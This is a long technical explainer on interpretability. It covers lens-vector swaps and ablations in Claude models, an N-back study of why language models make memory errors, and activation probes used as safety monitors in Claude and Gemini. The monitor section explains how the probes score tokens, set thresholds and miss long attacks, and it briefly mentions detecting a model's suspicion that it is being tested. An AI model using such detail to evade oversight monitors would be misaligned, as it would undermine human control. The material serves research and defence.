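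All these swaps used lens vectors, so they don't show whether other parts of the activation would have worked equally well. To test this, the researchers built a probe for each unspoken concept without using the lens. For China, they averaged the activations over prompts that hint at China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each probe into its J-space part, which 25 lens vectors could reproduce, and the remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10% to 15% of the variance. They then repeated the swap with each part on 90 two-step questions.

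| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 6% |

For the last row, the researchers clamped the concept's lens coordinates, holding them at their values from the unmodified run, so later layers could no longer rewrite the concept in the form that the lens reads. This removed most of the remainder's effect, which had therefore probably depended on that rewriting. The comparison between 61% and 28% is somewhat biased in favour of the J-space, since the lens selects directions that strongly affect the output. The drop from 28% to 6% is better evidence that the J-space part carries the step.

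### One swap for several questions

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model uses the same record of France to answer different kinds of questions. They used prompts such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of", and made the same swap of France for China inside the model each time. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent. If it kept a separate record of France for each kind of question, changing one record would have affected only one kind of answer.

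The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions and four items in each category. Each item can be swapped for any of the other three, which gives 12 swaps per question and 192 trials over the 16 questions. The swap produced the answer that fits the new item in 76 trials, and in 101 at double strength.

Success varied widely between categories. At normal strength, the swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. The other 34 successes were with months and animals, mostly months. When a swap failed, the model usually gave the right answer for the original item, but the answer for the replacement often appeared further down its list of predictions. The edit seems to have moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough, which would explain why doubling the edit's strength helped.

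### Changing what a model reports

In a similar test of verbal report, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. They could read "Soccer" in the model's internal state just before it answered, and when they swapped it for "Rugby", the model said it had been thinking of rugby. They repeated this with 14 categories, using only replacements that were not among the model's ten most likely answers.

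They again compared the J-space part of a concept with the remainder, after scaling all edits to the same size. This time they split the vectors obtained from the "Tell me about" prompts. Swapping the J-space parts moved the replacement into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 88% for the lens vectors themselves and 5% for the remainder. The remainder had no effect when the lens coordinates were held fixed.

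Success at report is less surprising than success on unspoken steps, because the lens is built from how activations affect what a model says. The experiments with injected concepts address this concern. The researchers wrote the opening of the model's reply, which claimed that it had noticed an implanted thought. Without further intervention, the model named "elephant", which was already readable at the comma after "If so" in the user's message. This suggested that the model drew its answer from what had been active there.

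When researchers injected a concept such as "lightning" into that message, the model named it in most trials. It named the concept only where the reply called for the thought, so the vector did more than push the model to say the word at every opportunity. Adding the remainder of a concept's vector produced few reports, even at several times the strength. However, a reply that opens with a claim of detection tests only which concept the model names, not whether it would have noticed anything unprompted.

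### Contents that are readable but not used

Gurnee and colleagues used eight passages, each in a language that was obvious but never named. One was the Spanish passage, in which "Spanish" is readable whatever the task. They swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question in four kinds of task.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
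| Infer something from it: a famous author | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Infer something from it: the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Infer something from it: the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |

In the last task, the passage contained a French sentence. If the model had compared that sentence with the language named in its J-space, the swap should have hidden the intrusion, because both would then have been French. Across the eight passages, the language was about equally readable in every task. The model's answers followed the swap in essentially every naming and inference trial, while its performance on continuation and detection hardly changed.

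The swap covered only the question, so the activations over the passage stayed intact. The model can presumably take the language from there when it continues the text, and may do so even though "Spanish" is active at the question. The experiment therefore shows that the model didn't use the readable label at those positions to continue the text, but it doesn't show how the model continued it. A word's strength in a lens doesn't show whether the model is using it for a given task, since the same word at the same strength determined the output in one task and had no effect in the other.

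The line-width task shows the reverse. The model breaks its lines at about the right column, but the lens shows no count. In one passage with lines about 46 characters long, replacing every count in the forties with the matching count in the sixties did not move the line break.

The same passage gave a different result when the question required the number itself. When asked for the length of the lines, the model answered "46". Numbers were now readable at 20 positions, and the swap changed the answer to "65". When asked for the first letter of the number, the model answered "F", and the swap changed this to "S", as in "sixty". Numbers were readable at even more positions in that task, although the model never wrote one. Eleven passages gave the same pattern. The network evidently has a usable measure of line length in every case and converts it into a readable number when a question requires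 one.

Whether a content is used can also depend on the layer. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Ablating "France" in late layers (75 to 92) made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Ablating it in earlier layers (38 to 54) left naming almost unaffected but made the model say "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. As a control, an equally large change along another country's vector had a much smaller effect. The early representation of "France" was therefore needed for avoiding the word, which an experiment that tested only naming would have missed.

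### Removing the readable contents altogether

To test how much a model depends on its readable contents as a whole, which swapping single concepts doesn't show, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten most active lens vectors at every token position. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers. They kept any vector whose token was among the model's ten most likely next words, because removing it would have stopped the model from giving its answer rather than from working it out.

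Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It had far less effect on most predictions in ordinary documents. The predictions that did change usually depended on something the model had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In those cases, the model still wrote fluently but produced a generic continuation.

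Next, the researchers tested the model on fourteen tasks. Performance on five dropped little or not at all, even under heavy ablation: answering multiple-choice questions, finding the odd word out, extracting an answer from a passage, judging sentiment and judging grammar. Performance on seven others fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5: decoding a cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, two-step reasoning, translating and writing sonnets.

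Trivia questions and many multiple-choice questions both require facts, so the need for facts can't explain the division. One difference is that the model has to produce the answer to a trivia question rather than choose it from a list. The researchers say they can't predict whether a given task will depend on the J-space.

The other two tasks used the same mathematics word problems, with the model answering directly in one and writing out its reasoning in the other. Ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its reasoning. The researchers' explanation is that the written steps hold intermediate results that the residual stream would otherwise have to carry.

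The design of the ablation may also contribute. When a model writes out the sum ending in 49, it is about to write "42" at one point. That token is then among its most likely next words, which the ablation doesn't remove. A model that answers directly is about to write "49", so the ablation can remove 42. Written reasoning therefore protects intermediate results from this particular ablation as well as storing them, and the battery's results can't separate the two effects.

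The researchers used stricter controls in a related experiment, where models described their stream of consciousness. Ablating the ten strongest lens vectors in layers 38 to 54 made the language of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 much more mechanical and detached. Other changes of the same size, at the same layers and positions, barely changed it. The ablation also made the models more detached when they described how a person felt on opening an unexpected letter, so the effect was not specific to how they described themselves.

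### When an intervention misleads

A swap can succeed because the vector already contains the answer. If the vector for "spider" overlapped with the one for "8", and "ant" with "6", swapping the animals would also swap part of the answers, even if the model never looked up the number of legs. To check for this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the unspoken step with direct swaps of the answers over different ranges of layers. If the overlap were responsible, both should work at the same depth, but swaps of the unspoken step took effect about 17 percent earlier in the median case.

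Nanda considers a subtler version of this objection. The model might represent a general "Frenchness" and add "capital city" to get Paris, without representing France as a separate step. France and Paris would then share a direction, and swapping either should work about equally well. He thinks the comparison of depths makes this unlikely for Claude. But in his group's replication on Qwen, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the unspoken step on some prompts.

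He is also less convinced by a test in Chinese. Asked for the opposite of "small", the model answers with the Chinese word for "big", while the lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". This may mean the model works partly in English, but words with the same meaning in two languages probably have similar vectors, so the swap could have changed the Chinese answer directly.

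An edit can also be so large that it pushes the activation outside its normal range. A simple measure of size is the length of the change divided by the length of the original activation. For the swap from (3, 1, 5) to (1, 3, 5), the ratio is 2.83/5.92, or about 0.48, and at double strength it is about 0.96. Bhalla and colleagues used this ratio to compare methods for pushing a model's text towards a topic such as yoga. As the edits grew, success rose and then levelled off, and very strong edits made the text collapse into repetition with every method. In one example with the logit lens, Gemma 2 wrote about yoga retreats in Costa Rica at a ratio of 0.6, while in another, at 0.7, it wrote little except the word "yoga".

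A test that only counts mentions of yoga would score both texts as successes. Bhalla and colleagues therefore had a language model rate how coherent each text was, and checked its ratings against human ratings. Among texts close to normal coherence, edits with the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and edits with the tuned lens about 60%. Asking the model to write about the topic worked better than any edit. A researcher testing whether a content is used should look for the weakest edit that produces the predicted answer and check that unrelated answers stay the same.

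Interventions are harder to interpret when outputs are long. Nanda has less trust in those whose result depends on text the model samples, including one that removed words about being tested. Such an edit may only keep the model from writing certain words, and their absence may then change the rest of the text.

When an ablation has no effect, the model may have reached the same result by another route, as later attention heads seemed to do in the "Aunt Sally" experiment. The researcher has to block each route alone and then both together, as with a fact that a document states twice. Gurnee and colleagues' clamping tests cover only the route by which a concept re-enters the J-space, so an ablation that did no harm in their battery may still have removed something the model normally uses.

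A failed swap may mean only that the vector was a poor match for the model's own representation. The 48 failures with number words may have occurred because the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or because the representation of "three" it computes with doesn't align with the lens vector for that word. Before an edit, the researcher can measure how closely the activation aligns with the original concept's lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues found that this measure predicted success well, with countries at the top and number words at the bottom. If the alignment is weak, a failed swap isn't evidence that the concept went unused.

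When swapping one concept's vector for another's doesn't change the answer, trying a different vector for the same concept can help show whether the model was using it. The Jacobian lens has no single vector for "Tchaikovsky" because the name spans several tokens, and swapping the vectors for first fragments such as "tch" and "beeth" did not change the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven using template-lens vectors for the whole names changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", which showed that the model had been using the composer's identity.

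A vector that is good for reading may be bad for editing. Bhalla and colleagues' linear probes detected their topics with 100% accuracy on both training and test texts, but they needed much larger edits than the lenses did to change what the models wrote. A successful edit also doesn't identify the direction that the model itself uses. Edits with sparse autoencoders were nearly at right angles to edits with lenses, even on topics where both worked.

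Nanda expects errors in the lens vectors to matter more for editing than for reading. An inexact vector removes only part of a concept, and strengthening the edit to compensate also strengthens the error. He still considers the swaps of unspoken steps some of the most convincing evidence that models store intermediate results and compute with them.

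## Finding the cause of memory errors in the N-back task

A language model has every earlier word of its text in the key-value cache, but it can still misuse one. In October 2026, Gong tried to find the step where this happens by using attention records, patching, a probe and edits on a single memory test. The results show how much interpreting each method depends on the others.

### Letters, lures and a score

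In the N-back task, which Kirchner introduced in 1958, people see letters one at a time and decide whether each matches the letter N positions earlier. In 2-back, the last letter of "k, r, t, r" is a match because the letter two positions back, the target, is also "r". The last letter of "r, t, k, r" is not a match because the target is "t". However, this sequence has another "r" three positions back. Psychologists call such a repeat at the wrong distance a lure. *Transfer after Working Memory Updating Training*, which used a version with numbers, included lures so that people couldn't rely on a vague sense of having seen an item recently. Lures typically make people slower and less accurate, according to *Does Extreme Language Control Training Improve Cognitive Control?*

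Accuracy is a poor score for this task because most letters aren't matches. If 8 of 24 letters are matches, someone who always answers "no match" is right 67% of the time. Psychologists therefore prefer a measure of sensitivity called $d'$, which *Changes in Brain Network Efficiency and Working Memory Performance in Aging* gives as

$$d' = Z(\text{hit rate}) - Z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of matches that a person reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that the person reports as matches. $Z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Since 80% of the curve lies below +0.84 and 20% lies below −0.84, a person with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a $d'$ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. Someone who answers "match" to 20% of matches and 20% of non-matches has a $d'$ of 0.

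### Is the model doing the right task?

In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023), Gong, Wan and Wang ran what appears to be the first N-back test of a language model. They chose a $d'$ of about 1 to mark a capacity limit, and GPT-3.5 fell to that level at N = 3. Because people's performance also drops markedly at N = 3, Gong et al. concluded that the model's limit was strikingly similar to that of humans. In a version with positions on a grid, the model did better on larger grids, and they suggested that this might be because the positions interfere less with one another.

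A model can also score badly because it has misunderstood the instructions. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) had models name the letter from N positions back in every answer, which revealed what each model had retrieved. When told to do 2-back, Qwen 1.5 14B almost always named the previous letter, so it was doing 1-back. Gemma 2 27B began with 2-back and drifted to 1-back about halfway through, partly because its own mistakes served as examples. Llama 3.1 70B retrieved the right letter 99% of the time in 2-back and 57% of the time in 10-back. The 10-back figure rose to 72% when the prompt included worked examples of every version from 1-back up.

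Gong's study guards against both problems. It covers 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence of 24 letters. The correct answers to earlier letters were already filled in, so the models couldn't build on their own mistakes. Gong also looked for the rule (1-back, 2-back and so on) that best fitted each model's answers. This rule differed from the instructed one in 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models at N = 4 or more.

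The models still got worse as N grew, with a median $d'$ of 2.57 at N = 1, 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. At N = 2, they answered "match" to a median of 79% of the lures next to the target, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

### Two explanations of a lure error

According to the precision account, errors occur because attention lands on the wrong letter. Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, based this account on small transformers they trained on the task, mainly with one layer and one attention head. During training, the head's attention became concentrated on the letter N positions back. At larger N, attention was more spread out and accuracy was lower. In "r, t, k, r", for example, some of the attention that should go to "t" would go to the "r" beside it, and the model would read the wrong letter. Gong and Zhang cautioned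 that such a simple model can't be compared directly with large language models.

According to the interference account, the model attends to the right letter, but other letters interfere with its decision. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) found that models represent several remembered items in overlapping form, so recalling one requires suppressing the rest. In the example, the model would attend to "t", but traces of the earlier "r" would make the current letter look like a match.

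Both accounts predict errors on lures, so counting errors can't separate them. They differ in what they predict inside the model:

| | Precision account | Interference account |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on errors | Off the target | On the target |
| Information about where the matching letter was | Blurred by imprecise attention | Present in the activations |
| What should help most | Sharpening attention | Removing the other letters' content |

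### Where the heads look on errors

To find the attention heads that do the task, Gong patched the output of one head at a time between two sequences that differed only in the target letter and therefore had opposite correct answers. One head usually had a much larger effect than the others, and it was the same head at every N. At N = 2, patching that head alone restored 16% to 73% of the difference between the two runs, depending on the model.

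Gong then recorded how much attention the five most important heads put on the target's line, which contains the letter, its answer and a line break. The heads counted as on target if that line received at least as much attention as each of the lines before and after it. This criterion is lenient because heads that put 0.05 on the target, 0.04 on each neighbour and 0.87 elsewhere would pass.

The heads attended to the target in about 90% of cases when a model correctly reported a match, but in only about 25% when it correctly rejected a non-match. This suggests that the heads attend to earlier copies of the current letter, wherever those are, and that they attend to the target on a match because a copy is there.

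Misses, where the model overlooks a true match, are the best test of the precision account. The heads were off target on a median of only 16%, 7% and 8% of misses at N = 2, 3 and 4. For the rest, Gong trained a classifier to read the answer from the heads' outputs. In 41% to 57% of all misses, the heads were on target but the classifier read the wrong answer from their outputs. In another 27% to 43%, it read the right answer, so the error arose in later layers.

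The medians do not describe every model. In Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, the heads were off target on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. These heads also matter less in this model. Disabling the top ten lowers $d'$ by a median of 0.21, compared with about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models. Other heads may therefore account for much of Qwen2.5-14B's performance on the task, and Gong did not track what those heads attended to. The medians exclude GPT-2 Large because its top heads attended to none of the three lines.

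In 91% to 96% of lure errors, by contrast, a neighbouring line received more attention than the target. The precision account predicts this pattern, but Gong argues that a head that matches copies of "r" would attend to the lure anyway, because that is where the "r" is, and that the error lies in treating this "r" as a match. The argument is plausible, but attention records alone can't establish it. A stronger test would compare these errors with lures that the models correctly rejected. If the heads attend to the lure equally often in both cases, attention to the lure can't be what causes the error.

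### Information that the decision barely uses

To reject a lure, a model has to represent both which letter matched and where it was. Gong trained a linear probe to separate matches from lures using the residual stream at the current letter. The measure of the probe's performance is AUC, here the probability that it gives a randomly chosen match a higher score than a randomly chosen lure.

| | N = 2 | N = 3 |
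|---|---|---|
| Model's own preference for "match" (median AUC) | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Probe at the best depth (median AUC) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Lure errors that the probe identified as lures (median) | 95% | 86% |

The probe did no better than chance at the bottom of the stack, where the vector encodes only the current letter, so the layers must compute the information about position. This information was clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the output. The result was weaker in the GPT-2 family, where the probe recognised only 53% to 69% of the lure errors at N = 3.

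The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on many labelled examples, while the models were given an instruction and three solved sequences. The models may use the information poorly partly because they had so little to learn the task from. Even so, the probe results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models confuse adjacent positions, because nearly all the models represent the difference clearly.

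### Sharpening attention and blurring letters

Gong next intervened on all 15 models at N = 2, 3 and 4, except in two cases where the unmodified model was close to guessing. The experimenter sharpens a head by dividing its attention scores by a number below 1 before the softmax. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 normally give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing the scores by 0.67 first gives weights of about 0.78, 0.18 and 0.04.

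The other main edit weakens the encoding of letters that the model should ignore. Gong averaged the activations for each of the 20 letters in the task and subtracted the overall mean, which left 19 independent directions that encode letter identity. At every layer, the edit halves the component in these directions for every earlier item except the target. For example, if the first two entries of an activation encoded the letter, (4, 2, 7) would become (2, 1, 7).

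| Intervention | Median change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Blur all earlier letters except the target | +0.60 |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter instead (N = 2 and 3 only) | −1.54 |
| Replace the outputs of the top ten heads with their averages | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |

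Blurring improved $d'$ in 42 of 43 cases. The largest gain was in Qwen2.5-14B at 3-back, where $d'$ rose by 1.78, from 1.60 to 3.38. The unmodified model scored only 2.42 at 2-back. This matters because Qwen2.5-14B is the model whose attention pattern didn't fit the interference account.

Like removing a single random direction, removing the random subspace is a weak control because it takes away little of the letter content, less than 4% on average by Gong's calculation.

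A more serious problem is that blurring also affects attention. The model computes its keys from the residual stream, so once the lure's "r" is blurred, a head's query for "r" no longer matches it clearly. The edit also effectively marks the target by leaving only that letter intact. The gain is good evidence that the other letters hurt performance, but it doesn't show whether they attract attention or contaminate what the heads pass on. The case for contamination depends on combining this result with the misses and the probe.

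Xiong and colleagues also improved performance by suppressing letter content. Gong tested a version of their edit that removes a single direction at the positions where the model answers, and it raised $d'$ by only 0.11. Xiong and colleagues saw the largest gains in the weakest models, whereas the gains from blurring grew with model size, so the two edits may remove different things.

### Why sharpening does so little

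Gong explains the gap with a simple model of the decision, in which signal and unwanted letter content add up to one number. Let $S$ be the signal that separates matches from non-matches, and let $\beta$ be the shift in that separation due to the other letters. This shift is negative when lures push non-matches towards "match". The other letters also add random variation $\sigma_D$, and everything else adds $\sigma_z$. Removing a fraction $\alpha$ of the other letters' content gives

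$$d'(\alpha) = \frac{S + (1-\alpha)\,\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

With the made-up values $S = 2$, $\beta = -0.5$, $\sigma_D = 1$ and $\sigma_z = 0.5$, $d'$ is 1.5/1.12, or about 1.34, when nothing is removed. Removing half of the unwanted content raises it to 1.75/0.71, or about 2.47. If the three sharpened heads contribute a tenth of that content and sharpening halves their contribution, it removes only 5% of the total, and $d'$ rises to about 1.42. Many heads in many layers write letter content into the residual stream, and sharpening a few of them leaves the rest unchanged.

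Sharpening also can't correct a head that scores the lure above the target. Dividing all the scores by the same number keeps their order, so the position with the highest score gains weight even if it is the wrong one. In nearly all lure errors, a neighbouring line received more attention than the target, so sharpening would often have moved attention further away from the target. The small gain is therefore evidence against a version of the precision account in which attention is centred on the target but too spread out. It doesn't rule out errors in which a head attends most to the wrong position.

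Gong also tried sharpening or flattening every head at once, at N = 2 and 3. Slight flattening gave the best result in most cases, and sharpening was best in only 2 of 30. The unmodified heads already seem about as sharp as is useful.

For each attention head, Hu and Lewis measured the average attention on the letter the model was supposed to retrieve. The highest average for any head was 72% in Qwen 2 72B and 39% in the much weaker Qwen 1.5 14B, which fits the precision account. But in Llama 3.1 70B, the best model in their study, no head exceeded 9%. They couldn't explain this difference between the Qwen and Llama models.

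### Why a one-layer transformer is different

The precision account began with a transformer that has a single attention layer and no residual stream, and attention does limit such a model. The model outputs a weighted average of letter vectors, and an average with fixed weights doesn't show whether two letters are equal. Suppose there are two letters, coded as 0 and 1, and the model weights the current letter and the target equally. The matching pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) give averages of 0 and 1, while both non-matching pairs give 0.5. The matches lie on either side of the non-matches, so no single threshold separates them.

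Such a model can detect a match only by changing where it attends. Attention scores depend on the query and the key together, so a matching letter can receive more or less weight than a different one. When Gong fixed the attention of trained one-layer models on the current letter and the target, $d'$ fell to almost zero at every N, even though those are the two letters the task requires comparing.

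This finding also undermines the precision account where it should hold best. Across 300 one-layer models, $d'$ declined from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6, but a model's $d'$ had almost no correlation (−0.05) with how clearly it separated adjacent positions. $d'$ correlated much more strongly (0.62) with how much attention on the target changed between matches and non-matches. Every model attended more to a matching target at N = 1, but only 18% did at N = 6. The others detected a match by attending less to the target.

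A second layer removes the limit. The first layer can copy the letter from N positions back into the current position, and the second can compare the two letters there without competition from the rest of the sequence. Two-layer models with a residual stream and learned position codes reached a $d'$ between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N. Xiong and colleagues also found that a two-layer transformer can learn such tasks perfectly. However, the position code has to let a head pick out an exact distance. The two-layer models also failed when the code simply favoured nearer positions.

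All the pretrained models that Gong tested have at least six layers, which is enough for the task, so their errors must come from what they learned to do with those layers.

### How far the diagnosis reaches

The results favour interference as the cause of errors in most of these models, but the evidence comes from one artificial task with random letters. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards: GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. Gong warns that the account of individual heads may not hold for models with more than 14 billion parameters, because the heads found by patching matter less as models grow.

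Behavioural tests suggest that larger models have similar weaknesses. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters on a different retrieval task, and their accuracy fell steadily as interfering material accumulated, with no sign of levelling off. In *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs*, 15 frontier models were nearly perfect at repeating digits in order but did very badly at repeating them in reverse. Interference could explain these results, but a test that records only answers can't show which step fails.

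Softmax attention may not be the only cause of the decline. For the same task, Gong trained from scratch a state-space model whose input determines what it keeps. The model's $d'$ fell from 8.2 to 2.9 as N grew.

Blurring the other letters can't fix the errors, because the experimenter has to know which letter is the target, and a model that could already use this information would have little need of the edit. Having the model write the letters down is more practical. When Hu and Lewis had models list the recent letters before each answer, labelled by how far back each one appeared, even the weakest models retrieved the right letter much more often. They point out that this changes the task, since people taking the test have no time to recite the letters at every step.

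## Running a readout as a monitor and judging its alarms

Gong's memory test had a known right answer for every letter, so errors were easy to find. In everyday use, nobody knows beforehand which of a model's transcripts contain something wrong. A monitor applies a readout to every transcript and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, so people or slower programs need to examine only a small share.

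### Positions, layers and words

A vocabulary lens produces too many lists to check in a long transcript, so it makes sense to choose a few positions in advance. One is the end of the prompt, where the model has read the whole request but hasn't answered. Others are the start of the reply, where it begins to commit to an approach, and tool calls, where it acts, for instance by running code or sending an email.

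Some reactions appear while the model is still reading the user's message. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which a user mentions a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and adds "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", before the user had asked for anything, the Jacobian lens showed "safely" and "safe" if the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe" and "dangerous" if it was 8,000 mg. In the base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, the lens showed words like "pain" and "feels" for both doses. A monitor for an assistant should therefore cover the user's message too.

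For the lens, the natural choice of layers is the readable band. For a probe, the developer can test which layers work best.

The score can come from a probe, if labelled examples exist, or from counting how often words from a list appear in the lens's output. Word lists are quick to write but easy to get wrong. For example, a list for detecting that a model suspects it is being tested might include "fictional", "mock", "dummy" and "benchmark". The last three are also everyday programming terms, and "fictional" often ranks high at the start of the reply when a prompt tells Sonnet 4.5 to play a character.

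To set the threshold, the developer can run the monitor on live traffic without acting on its results (a shadow deployment). If alarms on 0.1% of traffic are tolerable, the threshold is the score that only 100 of 100,000 ordinary transcripts exceed. The developer then checks how many known bad transcripts exceed it, using examples that were not used to choose the words or train the probe.

### Why most alarms are false

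Suppose that 1 transcript in 10,000 is bad, and that the monitor detects 95% of the bad ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. A million transcripts then include 100 bad ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. So only 95 of 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94%. In general, if $p$ is the share of bad transcripts, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate,

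$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Detecting every bad transcript would raise this share only to 0.99%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 49%. When bad transcripts are rare, the share depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate, and a monitor with 99% accuracy can be nearly useless on its own.

An alarm that is wrong 99 times out of 100 shouldn't block a user or shut down a task, but it can trigger a second check that uses more resources. Suppose the monitor raises about 95 real alarms and 10,000 false ones. If the second check confirms 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 86 real and 100 false alarms remain, and a person can review those. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. If the same harmless transcripts trigger both, many more false alarms will get through.

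Establishing a low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. If a monitor raises no alarms on $n$ harmless transcripts, we can be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless transcripts with no alarms.

### Anthropic's probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers have built probes to detect harmful requests in live traffic, and they can collect labelled examples of such requests. Anthropic's first system for this purpose used separate language models to check the user's messages and the model's answers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the system increased the refusal rate by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

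Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use a linear probe to screen exchanges before a separate classifier sees them. The probe reads Claude's activations at all layers while Claude writes, and an exchange goes to the classifier only if the probe's score is high. The final decision uses 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

A probe that scores every token can raise a false alarm when a single score is unusually high. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues use a running average in which each new score has a fixed weight and the previous average has the rest. With a weight of one half and a starting average of zero, a single score of 8 followed by zeros gives averages of 4, 2 and 1, while three scores of 6 in a row give 3, 4.5 and 5.25. With a threshold of 5, only the sustained signal raises an alarm.

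Training has to deal with another problem, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may begin identically and only later diverge, one into harmful content. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared beginning, although nothing in it is harmful. So the researchers weight each token's error by how harmful the probe currently rates that token:

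$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the score averaged over the last 16 tokens. If three tokens have averaged scores of −4, −4 and 2, the third gets more than 99% of the weight, so scoring the first two as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. A high score in a harmless exchange also gets a large weight, so training penalizes false alarms heavily.

The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the model has already produced. For an all-layer probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

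In a shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

| System | Compute, relative to the first design | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
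| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The probe's clearest advantage is that it uses about one-fortieth of the computation the single classifier does. Its refusal rate was slightly higher than the previous two systems'. The figures in the last column are less certain than they look, because attackers found only two serious vulnerabilities in the second system, five in the third and one in the fourth.

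The 0.05% counts all refusals, including correct ones, so it isn't a false-alarm rate, though it limits how high that rate can be. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful, a million exchanges would include 100 harmful ones and 500 refusals, so at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this without knowing the true share of harmful exchanges. The probe alone also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. But its scores resembled a classifier's less closely than two classifiers' scores resembled each other, which makes it worthwhile as a second check.

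A developer can also choose to accept more false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the company is temporarily using a wider safety margin against attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards while it works to reduce its classifiers' false alarms.

### Google's probes and very long prompts

Google DeepMind uses probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the tests behind this, which they ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

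They chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Suppose one threshold gives 0.2% false alarms and 15% misses, and another gives 1% and 8%. With weights of 50 for false alarms and 5 for misses, the first has an average error of (50 × 0.2 + 5 × 15)/55 ≈ 1.55% and the second (50 × 1 + 5 × 8)/55 ≈ 1.64%. They would therefore choose the first, although it misses almost twice as many attacks. With equal weights, the second would have a much lower error.

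The hardest problem was prompt length. Gemini prompts can run to a million tokens, and averaging a probe's scores over the whole text dilutes the signal from a short attack. If 100 tokens score 10 and 900,000 score 0, the average is about 0.001. Using the highest score instead avoids this, but then any single token can cause a false alarm. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens sets off the monitor about 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

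Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe computes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and takes the highest average. All the probes in the table were trained only on short texts.

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the text | 1.05% | 0.5% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
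| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 16.78% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
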